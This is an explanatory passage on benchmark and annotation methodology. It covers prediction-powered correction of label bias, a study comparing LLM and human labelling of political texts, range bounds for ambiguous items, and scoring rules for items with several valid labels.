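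If the labels are a fixed answer key, one human-labelled sample is enough to correct the score of every tested model. If a judge marks free-text answers, people have to mark a sample of each model's answers, since the judge may score some models more leniently than others. In both cases the correction adjusts only the average and does not fix individual wrong labels.

Prediction-powered inference removes label bias but not item bias, because the 200 answers come from the same benchmark questions as the other 4,800. The corrected 76% estimates the score people would have given the chatbot on this benchmark, which may be far from its score on questions that people would have written.

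### When people and models find the same texts hard

The correction also assumes that each item has one right label, which may not be true of political speeches or hostile comments. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, replicated classification tasks from 14 political science papers, such as identifying whether a text mentions taxes or attacks an opponent. For each paper, they and 13 models labelled 100 texts using the same instructions. The three researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

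Krippendorff's alpha between people averaged 0.61 in the seven tasks on which they agreed most. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. In the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models.

To test whether the same texts were hard for both people and models, the researchers set aside one person's labels and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they differed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. The researchers measured this disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes, so it is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. It was 0.075 on texts with unanimous human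 labels and 0.250 on the others.

A clearer codebook, the written rules for applying the labels, reduced the disagreement. For a task about whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This is weak evidence that the new rules helped, because the people who relabelled the texts had written those rules and seen the texts before. The models had no memory of the earlier round. Most of the recent ones also agreed more with people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

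Nakamura and colleagues conclude that, on quality alone, there is little reason to prefer careful human labels to those of a good model, but agreement rates can't fully support that conclusion. Two annotators can match people equally often even if one makes its mistakes mostly about a particular group, as GPT-3.5 did with the interviews of Rohingya refugees. The human coders also had no training, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. People may also disagree about a text because it is difficult and some of them missed the one right answer.

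Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that people first label a small random sample and fix the codebook, then run several models on more texts and review the ones the models label differently. Reviewing these texts reveals unclear rules faster than reading more texts at random, but it will miss any text that all the models mislabel in the same way.

### Reporting a range

Some texts stay ambiguous under any reasonable codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounding the result by counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. If 300 of 1,000 comments are clearly hostile and 120 are ambiguous, the hostile share is between 30% and 42%. The FDA guidance similarly suggests calculating one set of figures with unclear test results counted as positive and another with them counted as negative.

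In the proposed method, people judge which texts in a random subset are ambiguous. Disagreement between models gives a provisional answer for the rest, and the human judgments are used to correct the total, much as in prediction-powered inference. The researchers advise calling a text ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow. The basic version also assumes that every label on a clear text is right. If a large share of the texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

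Bounds can work better for comparing two models than for scoring one. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no items has 120 ambiguous ones. A model that gets 748 of the clear items right scores between 74.8% and 86.8%, which is not very informative. But if a second model gets 708 of the clear items right, and the two give different answers on only 30 of the ambiguous items, the first model leads by between 1 and 7 points, however anyone settles the ambiguous items.

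### When to keep several labels

A single label makes sense if the item has a factual answer or the guidelines determine the label. For example, the year of a battle isn't ambiguous just because one annotator got it wrong. Several labels are better when trained annotators still disagree after the builder has clarified the guidelines, and each side accepts that the other's reason is valid.

Questions whose answers might differ between cultures are a common case. The SafetyBench team removed them, which simplified scoring but meant that the benchmark could not test how a model handles cultural differences. AlQadi and colleagues recommend allowing several valid answers where correctness depends on culture.

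The builder then has to choose a scoring rule. If six of ten trained annotators call a comment hostile and four give valid reasons for calling it harmless, a majority label gives no credit to a model that answers "harmless". The builder could accept either answer, but then the item can't distinguish models that choose one from models that choose the other. Another option is to have the model estimate what share of people would call the comment hostile, and compare its estimate with 60%. This needs more annotators per item, because a different ten people could easily have produced a share of 40% or 80%.

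*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends publishing each annotator's labels alongside the adjudicated ones. Builders can still use a single label for scoring, and other researchers can see which labels were close decisions and recalculate the scores under a different rule.
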